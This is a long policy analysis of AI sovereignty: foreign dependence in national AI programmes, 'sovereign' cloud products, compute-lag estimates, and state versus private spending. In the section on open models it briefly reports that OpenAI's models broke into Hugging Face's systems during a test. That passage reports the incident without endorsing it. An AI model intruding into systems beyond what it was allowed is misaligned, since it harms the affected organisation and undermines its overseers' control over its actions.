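There is little evidence that the networks won China political concessions, and no publicly known case of China switching off a foreign network to get its way. China did make threats over Huawei, but it used access to its own market as leverage. In December 2019 its ambassador to Germany hinted at consequences for German carmakers if Berlin excluded the company. After Sweden banned Huawei in 2020, the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson's share of a major Chinese 5G contract fell from about 11 percent to 2 percent.

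The United States has used trade in the same way on behalf of its technology companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Canadians' heavy use of American platforms had given Canada something to tax, but Canada retreated because it needed to sell goods to Americans.

States can also use networks to spy. *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and Huawei had helped equip, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and Huawei denied wrongdoing, and the African Union signed a new agreement with Huawei the next year. If the report was right, China gained intelligence without threatening anyone or losing its customer. An AI service that handles a ministry's documents would offer a similar opportunity, but an open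 model on the ministry's own servers would not, unless someone had tampered with the software.

### Copies that stay and services that stop

Open models spread easily because users don't have to trust the developer to keep supplying them. For the same reason, the developer's government cannot threaten to take them away. Goujon and colleagues give an example from this summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face, an American company, first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then contained the attack with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, running on its own machines. The Chinese government could not have prevented this use or demanded anything in return.

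A government can withdraw a hosted service, as the United States did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, but the threat of withdrawal is only as strong as the loss it would cause the customer. Suppose a ministry would lose €50 million if its American model stopped working for a month. It might accept a demand that cost it €40 million. If it had a fallback ready, it might lose only €5 million, and the same threat would no longer be enough to make it accept.

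Huawei's phones show how far such hedging can go. In May 2019 American export restrictions led Google to stop supplying its Android services for new Huawei models. Huawei introduced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, that August, and by early 2024 it had overtaken Apple's iOS in China, according to the research firm Counterpoint. HarmonyOS has done poorly in most other countries, where customers want Google's apps. Google lost a customer in China because of the restriction, but Huawei suffered lasting damage abroad. A state with a large home market can replace the technology it loses in a cut-off more easily than a state with a small one.

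Washington therefore has real power to disrupt, but each use of it gives more customers a reason to prepare a fallback. Beijing's open models, by contrast, are popular but give it little control. Goujon and colleagues expect Beijing to try to turn their popularity into reliance on Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centres. Some Chinese developers have begun to require larger commercial users to negotiate separate licences. That could bring in revenue, but it would also give foreign companies a reason to switch to another model, which they could do quickly.

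## Whether national programmes buy independence

Governments outside the United States and China have backed at least 184 AI projects since the end of 2022, partly to depend less on foreign suppliers. Most run on foreign technology, usually American. They can still protect a country against specific risks, such as suddenly losing access to a foreign model.

### Who the partners are

The count comes from the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The index includes a project only if a government has made a documented commitment, contributed money or resources, and described domestic AI capacity as a national interest. A ministry's subscription to ChatGPT does not count. If the budget is public, the government must have put in at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. The chips must be in the country or its region.

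CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August, covers 184 projects, 63 percent of which have a foreign partner. Four fifths of the projects with a foreign partner have an American one, so about half of all projects do. The April edition covered 139 projects, about 70 percent of which had a foreign partner, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. CNAS counts as a partner any organisation whose technology a project cannot do without, even if the two have no formal agreement, so Nvidia is a partner in any supercomputer that uses its chips.

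Nvidia's share of infrastructure projects also fell, from 52 percent in the figures that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cited in June to 45 percent in August. Some of this fall probably reflects what projects leave out of their announcements rather than progress towards independence. The listed partners of A.X K1, a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, are all Korean, but SK Telecom trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. The entry for a planned health supercomputer in Galicia lists only Spanish and EU bodies and does not specify the chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national compute project outside China doing without American technology in the near term, so the true share for infrastructure is probably close to 100 percent.

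The index also treats weak and strong dependence the same. Of the 25 national model projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama, which Meta cannot take back. A government that relies on an American company to run its cloud is in a much weaker position, but the index counts both kinds of project as having an American partner.

Some countries train models from scratch instead of building on a foreign one. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of model projects now do this. All of these models are far behind the frontier, and two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3.

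Few governments are spending on the scale that independence would require. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two thirds. These totals include both money already spent and announced plans. Four in ten countries in the index back only one project each.

### What strategies overlook

Liu and Turobov's comparison of policies with supply chains helps explain why so much dependence remains. They count a country as having a position in the chain if a company headquartered there supplies an element of it, such as helium or chip design, or if anyone produces that element in the country. For each element that a policy names, they record whether the government funds, restricts, monitors, requires or facilitates the activity, or only aspires to it.

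The documents concentrate on visible things such as language models and capital investment, and often omit the materials, packaging and networking equipment that a data centre needs to work. A government can therefore pay for chips and still need foreign switches and cables to connect them. It can also overlook its strengths. Vietnam, for example, hosts plants that assemble and test chips, which could give it bargaining power even though foreign companies own much of the activity.

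These counts are a limited guide to power. They give ASML's lithography machines the same weight as an input that dozens of companies could supply. A policy may also name an activity that the country barely has. India's documents mention eight talent-related elements, but India may not have a position in all eight. Liu and Turobov caution that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor the location of its factory proves that the government controls the activity.

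### How a data centre at home can stay dependent

Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. It keeps government data in the emirate, but Oracle, an American company, operates the cloud. The emirate controls where its data is but has much less control over the service that processes it.

American companies now sell many "sovereign" AI products. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), written for Stanford HAI, uses public announcements to review the main ones from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found Nvidia "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. It also cites an estimate that sovereign AI brings Nvidia roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue.

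The cloud products differ mainly in who operates them:

| Arrangement | What the customer gains | What the foreign supplier still controls |
|---|---|---|
| An American company runs the cloud with extra controls | Data stays in the country, and the customer can hold the encryption keys | The service itself, under US law |
| A local company runs American cloud software | Some protection from US demands for data | New software, security fixes and technical support |
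| Local staff run a system disconnected from the supplier's network | Some protection from a remote shutdown as well | Fixes, support and replacement hardware |

Encryption keys protect stored data well, because the cloud company cannot read a file without them. But an AI model has to work on readable data, so the customer also needs hardware that hides the data from the company during processing. Neither measure stops the company from suspending the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they would go to court to fight any order to suspend it, which implies that they cannot rule out such an order.

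Local operators offer more protection from American demands for data under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. In France, S3NS, controlled by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower.

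Losing software support causes trouble more slowly than a suspended service does. A disconnected data centre can keep running its existing software after the supplier leaves. Over the following months, its operators would find security flaws they could not fix and new models that the old software did not support. Moving to another supplier's chips could require them to rewrite much of their code.

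Hardware also wears out. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, more than half of them caused by the chips or their memory. Many such faults need only a restart, but a large site must replace some chips every year and eventually all of them. If the replacements need an American export licence, the US government has another chance to refuse. Export controls on Nvidia chips have already caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

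Suppliers can also withdraw for their own reasons. OpenAI has shelved Stargate UK, the British part of its data-centre programme, without any order from Washington. A government that had counted the project as national capacity could have done no more to save it than any other customer.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often rearrange dependence on American companies instead of ending it. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all funded Stanford HAI, and one team member consults for Google. These ties make the criticism more credible, since it is unflattering to the sponsors. Readers might be more careful with the advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers, which would benefit the sponsors.

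### How far behind a country would stay

A government might accept foreign chips if they let it train models almost as good as the leaders'. Its lag would depend on how much less compute it has and how quickly it can add more. If the leader has R times as much compute as the country, and the country's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the country reaches the leader's present level after t years, where g^t = R and so t = ln(R)/ln(g).

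Woodward and Rogoyski compare a planned European gigafactory of about 100,000 chips with Colossus 2, the American company SpaceXAI's data centre, which has about 550,000, or 5.5 times as many. A country that started with the gigafactory's compute and tripled it every year would need ln(5.5)/ln(3), or about 1.55 years, to match Colossus 2's current compute. If the leading company's compute also tripled every year, it would still be 5.5 times the country's by then, and the country would remain about 19 months behind.

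More recent figures change the answer a little. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. At that rate the lag is 17 months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November and Colossus 2 second. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle's computing power at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If each gigafactory chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, R would be only 2.8 and the lag about ten months. However, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 this year, which would bring the lag back to 17 months.

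All of these calculations assume the gigafactory is open today. The first gigafactory may not open until the second half of 2028, and every month of waiting adds a month to the lag unless the site gets better chips in the meantime. If each of its 100,000 chips were eight times as fast as an H100, the site would open with 800,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than New Carlisle has now. Europe would then be nearly two years behind on opening day.

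The country also has to keep spending. If its budget stayed flat and better chips let each euro buy 40 percent more computing power every year, its compute would grow 40 percent a year in the long run, while the leader's tripled each year.

| Yearly growth in the country's compute | Leader's advantage now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold, like the leader's | 5.5 times | 5.5 times | 5.5 times | 5.5 times |
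| 1.4-fold, with a flat budget | 5.5 times | 12 times | 25 times | 54 times |
| None, with no new chips | 5.5 times | 17 times | 50 times | 149 times |

With a flat budget, the country would take five years to reach the leader's present level. To keep the leader's advantage at 5.5 times, it would have to spend about 2.1 times as much each year as it did the year before. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion. A government that began with a $4 billion site would need one worth about $39 billion three years later.

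If better training methods halve the compute a model needs every eight months, the requirement falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Together with better chips, this would let the country with a flat budget build a model as good as today's best in about 15 months instead of five years. But it would have to know the methods, and leading developers keep many of theirs secret. The leader would also be using them on far more chips, so the country could match today's best model and still be behind.

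The formula also leaves out staff. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and experienced staff are hard to hire whatever the salary. A national site must also divide its chips among universities, startups and ministries, while a private developer can devote most of a site to one training run. The real lag is therefore likely to be longer than calculated.

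If the country's and the leader's compute both grew more slowly, only doubling each year, the country's lag would rise from 19 months to about two and a half years. The country would be no worse off, because the leader would advance only as far in that time as it now does in 19 months.

### Training and running models as national goals

Most governments do not need to train a frontier model to keep their hospitals and tax offices working. Woodward and Rogoyski separate control over training from control over inference and estimate the cost of several less ambitious goals. The last column follows from the forms of dependence that remain under each goal.

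| Goal | Rough cost | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train frontier models | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus the site | Being refused the best foreign models | Foreign chips, and falling behind if spending slows |
| Run open models for government and critical services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden withdrawal of a foreign model | Weaker models and foreign chips |
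| Adapt open models to national needs | Less than $10 million per model | Poor service in languages that companies neglect | Reliance on others for better base models |
| Control data by law and audit AI systems | Modest, mainly for lawyers and institutions | Foreign access to sensitive data | Loss of the service |
| Test models and train staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Buying or running systems badly | Loss of the service |

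A country could build 40 inference systems at $100 million each for the price of one $4 billion training cluster. It would hardly need 40, so most of the money could go to schools, power lines or cyber defence. Analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski think inference accounts for most of AI's economic value and nearly all of its legal exposure, although most announced investment goes to training.

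The two are harder to separate in hardware than in budgets. A gigafactory can run models when it is not training them, and its owners could give hospitals priority in an emergency. But a government that only wanted a fallback would probably choose several smaller sites, so that one power cut or flood could not disable them all.

Britain has mostly bought the cheaper forms of control over AI. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can test models, adapt them and run them for public services, but it cannot buy a guarantee that Americans will keep selling it their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a problem more for diplomats than for engineers.

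In cyber defence, even a good fallback model may not be enough against attackers with better ones. Only access to frontier models removes this risk, and for most countries a contract or treaty with a leading supplier is a more realistic way to get that access than a national training programme.

Running even a modest system at home can emit far more carbon than using a foreign cloud. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* calculates that a 1,024-chip cluster would emit 14,330 tons of carbon dioxide a year in Bangladesh, compared with 412 tons for the same work in a Swedish data centre. Bangladesh could rent computing power in Sweden for everyday work and keep a smaller system at home for emergencies, but service would be slower whenever it relied on that system.

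### What partial control is worth

Defenders of national programmes can accept nearly all of this evidence and still support the spending. They only have to show that a programme would leave a country better off in a crisis or a negotiation than doing nothing, even if it cannot make the country independent.

A simple measure of independence can hide that benefit. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes dividing the compute a country controls by all the compute it uses, and proposes a similar ratio for frontier models. A country that uses 10 units of its own compute and 90 foreign units scores 10 percent. If it doubles its own capacity, its score rises to only 18 percent, but it would have twice as much compute left if the foreign supply were cut off. Losing the foreign compute would raise its score to 100 percent but leave it much weaker. Clancy and Naugle therefore measure a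 country's total AI power separately.

Partial control has worked in one Swiss case. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, the Swiss open model, to translate confidential documents, and according to CNAS, the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton doesn't need a model that can do harder work, such as proving theorems, so its success is weak evidence about whether Apertus could replace the best American models there.

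There is also evidence that customers gain bargaining power when they can buy elsewhere. American cloud companies have expanded their sovereign products, which cost more and are more complicated to run, because European governments were becoming more willing to buy from local companies. That willingness affected suppliers' terms even for customers who stayed. It has had less effect on the US government. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) observes that the technology underneath the "sovereign" systems the government promotes is still American or under American control.

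The argument about skills is plausible but harder to test. SK Telecom's engineers spent about 73 days on the main training run for A.X K1 and learned things they could not have learned by renting ChatGPT. National programmes have also given local developers in some countries their first real access to AI chips. Nobody has shown how many of these people stay, or whether a government would have trained more people by paying for work on existing open models.

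Data centres alone create few jobs. An American development agency's $300 million investment in the company Africa Data Centres produced 31.3 megawatts of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs. Many governments also lack the staff and money to use what they announce. Stanford FSI's workshop summary *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a significant gap between national ambitions and the capacity to carry them out. CNAS finds that only a handful of places, including India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes in all three of compute, models and data.

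The case for spending is strongest when a government can name the service it wants to protect and check that the protection works. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly moving critical work from a rented foreign model to an open model run on domestic hardware. A hospital that did this for a day would learn which tasks failed, how many chips it needed and whether its staff could run the system without the supplier's help.

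## Whether governments or companies decide who leads

Companies pay for most AI development, which weakens the case that state strategy decides which country leads. But a comparison of budgets leaves out governments' authority to approve power lines, license exports and admit foreign researchers.

### Public budgets and private spending

Five American companies plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. Most of this goes into data centres and chips, though some pays for warehouses and rockets.

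| | Public money | Companies' capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $3 billion a year for civilian AI research | Up to $828 billion from five companies |
| China | 1.24 trillion yuan (about $170 billion) in 2025 for all science and technology | 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure |
| European Union | About €1 billion a year from EU research programmes, and up to €10 billion over several years for gigafactories | No comparable total; the gigafactories need about €20 billion of private money over several years |

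The European gigafactory plan would cost about as much as Amazon spends in two months. The Chinese public figure comes from China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. It covers every field of science, and the government publishes no total for AI. Georgetown University researchers put public spending on AI research at a few billion dollars in 2018. The company figure comes from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which estimates that China is investing 15 to 20 percent as much as the United States.

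Public and private money are hard to separate in China. Rhodium Group's total includes the state-owned telecom companies. Private venture capital collapsed after 2021. In 2023, government funds and state-owned companies supplied 78 percent of the money in Chinese private equity and venture funds, according to Rhodium's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*.

American public support is easy to miss because much of it is tax relief. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new servers in the first year instead of over several years. On $100 billion of servers, this lowers the first year's tax bill by about $17 billion compared with the old schedule. That is over five times the federal budget for civilian AI research, though the government recovers most of it later through smaller deductions. States give up revenue too. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers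 Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion.

Some Chinese commentators argue that markets will never supply enough money for AI, because the investment takes a long time to pay off and much of the benefit goes to others. One of them, quoted in China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, thinks China's state banks and funds can provide the "patient capital" that AI needs. American investors have so far proved the general claim about markets wrong, but it fits China better. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

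The Chinese state has only partly filled that gap. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* found that the state supports semiconductors most heavily, and Rhodium expects any further state-led investment to favour chips over frontier laboratories. However, ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds in Chinese AI.

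### Permits, visas and contracts

Electricity is probably where a government can help a rich company most. In October, the Commerce Department offered four makers of power-related chips $389 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026). The five big-spending American companies spend that much in about four hours, and a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more, at $500 million or above.

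In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and offer federal land for them. But American states regulate the utilities that connect most data centres, and towns decide what developers may build. In China, state-owned companies run the grid and can build lines before customers arrive.

Only a government can approve a controlled export or issue a work visa. The U.S. Department of Commerce, for example, agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips. Visas affect who can work in American AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. In September 2025 Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main work visa for foreign engineers. OpenAI can easily pay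 that for someone it wants, but a university or small startup may have to hire someone else.

Government contracts matter less to the leading laboratories than they once might have. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Going by the comparison in *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic now have combined annual revenue of roughly $100 billion, and $200 million is about 0.2 percent of that. A contract that size would matter much more to Mistral or a new chip designer.

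### Intel, the Genesis Mission and China's provinces

In August 2025 the US government bought about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company for chip manufacturing. Intel received the cash without meeting the construction milestones attached to its original grants. The next month, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, though there is no proof that it did so because of the government's stake. The stake has not reduced TSMC's dominance in making the best AI chips. Intel's disappointing forecast contributed to a sharp fall in technology shares on 30 October 2026.

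The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, uses the Energy Department's existing national laboratories and their scientific data. The department wants to connect these to AI models and supercomputers so that scientists can work faster. One planned machine, Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, Solstice will have about a third of the computing power of Anthropic's New Carlisle site.

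That would be a large machine for public science, but it relies on companies for the chips and much of the engineering. Critics say the programme takes money from other research, and researchers complained they had only six weeks to write proposals. The mission may well speed up work on fusion or materials, but it is less likely to affect which country has the best general-purpose model, because the companies that build those models have more compute.

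Chinese provinces and cities have subsidised data centres for years, and many have stood idle. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that an official Communist Party publication was still warning in November 2026 about data centres without enough demand.

Beijing has had more success steering companies that were already spending. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that ByteDance is giving domestic chips a larger share of its growing budget, partly to reduce political risk and partly because Beijing wants it to.

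### Successes and failures of state planning

None of today's leading frontier developers began as a state project. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the American export controls of 2022 and at first used them mainly for trading research. No ministry had chosen it to lead Chinese AI. OpenAI began in 2015 with private donations and later raised about $13 billion from Microsoft, while Anthropic relied heavily on Amazon and Google.

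Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to make the country a leader in AI. The ministry spent roughly 54 billion yen over ten years on computers that would reason by applying logical rules to large stores of knowledge. Researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted special hardware. By 1992 the ministry was giving the software away. The project trained many engineers, but it had committed to one technical approach before anyone knew which would work, and modern AI came from neural networks instead.

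States have done better with chips. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, when private investors were reluctant. American national laboratories did much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s, partly with money from a group of companies led by Intel. ASML later turned the technology into a product. RAND, an American research organisation, credits China's state-directed industrial system with impressive technological gains.

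Public money also supported neural networks before they were profitable. A Canadian institute with government funding backed Geoffrey Hinton's research on them from 2004, when few companies were interested. Private laboratories built on this publicly funded research, though no government planned the companies that profited from it. The case for crediting the state with today's American lead depends on decisions made twenty to forty years ago, most of which were not part of an AI strategy.

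### When governments and companies disagree

Companies often want the government to help them without telling them what to do. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The next month its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that federal guarantees could make borrowing for chips cheaper. She withdrew the remark within a day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

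Nvidia has mostly wanted looser government restrictions, and its lobbying helped defeat chip legislation in 2025. But the government is divided, so a company that loses an argument with one part of it can often find allies in another. In November 2026, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on the AI chip shipments to China that a Republican administration had approved. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, said the approvals raised doubts about the national security reviews, according to Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026).

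The US government has treated Anthropic the most inconsistently. In early 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In June the Commerce Department forced it to switch off its newest models. By November the administration was reportedly planning to name it one of more than two dozen "AI national champions", along with Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.

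*Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan, first reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, to bundle American companies' products to help them win foreign customers from Chinese rivals. Nvidia was on the list of champions even though Jensen Huang had resigned as its chief executive three days before the report. The Commerce Department announced its first 33 export packages the day after the report, but on 19 November *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) still described the list of champions as only a reported plan.

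Governments have usually used the term "national champion" for a company they hoped to make big. Most of the American companies on the reported list already dominate their markets, so the government would be choosing companies that have already succeeded. The government might still help them sell abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits official lobbying with $383 billion of deals since January 2025, more than five times the total for the same period under President Biden. But that figure covers all industries, and the department does not estimate how many customers would have bought anyway. Officials have warned that they have too few staff for this work, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

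### The November votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock counts 13 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found that opponents were angry about utility bills and pollution. In Ohio, several measures passed with more than 70 percent of the vote.

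Most of these places are small, and a developer can look for land in another town. State elections may matter more. Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a pause on data-centre construction, as has Hannah Pingree in Maine. Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged her predecessor to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. Georgia and Texas are among the biggest markets for new data centres. If the cost of delay is proportional to a site's size, a one-year pause would cost a planned gigawatt site about $5 billion.

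The industry's political spending did not overcome this opposition. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on the elections, but Ruddock judges that the spending achieved little.

A national strategy that depends on data centres therefore needs the consent of people who may gain little from them. Washington could offer towns a better bargain, for example by making developers pay for new power lines. It could also try to override local rules, but that would probably make residents angrier. Chinese local governments compete for data centres, which speeds up construction but also helps explain why so many have stood idle.

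### What governments can start, speed up and stop

Governments can start basic research and, with luck and decades of patience, a chip industry. They can also pay for national models below the frontier. The evidence that they can create a frontier developer is much weaker. A government trying to do so now would have to choose the right people and methods in a field where today's leaders were hard to predict, then match private budgets that grow every year. The United States could afford this, since it spends about $1 trillion a year on defence, but it has little reason to spend the money while investors are funding frontier developers.

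Governments can speed up companies that already have money and a workable plan by providing power, permits, visas and early orders. This help does much less where customers or engineers are missing, as the idle Chinese data centres show. It could still decide a close race between two companies in different countries.

Governments act fastest when they are stopping something, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent is already considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers because of the remote-access rule, which is only two weeks old. But stopping one activity can strengthen another, and this rule benefits the chipmakers that Beijing has spent years trying to build up.

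The claim that leadership depends on state strategy fits chips fairly well but is too strong for models and data centres in 2026. It could become truer if private money ran short. Four of the five big American spenders spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter, and Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October, partly because of worries about AI spending. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have nevertheless committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

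Chinese companies face the same problem with less revenue. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than they generated in the first half of the year, and DeepSeek is trying to raise at least $11.9 billion, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks financing will probably matter more than chip controls in the long run. If investors in both countries invested less, a government that kept lending to its AI companies or buying their compute could gain a lead that its spending could not secure today.
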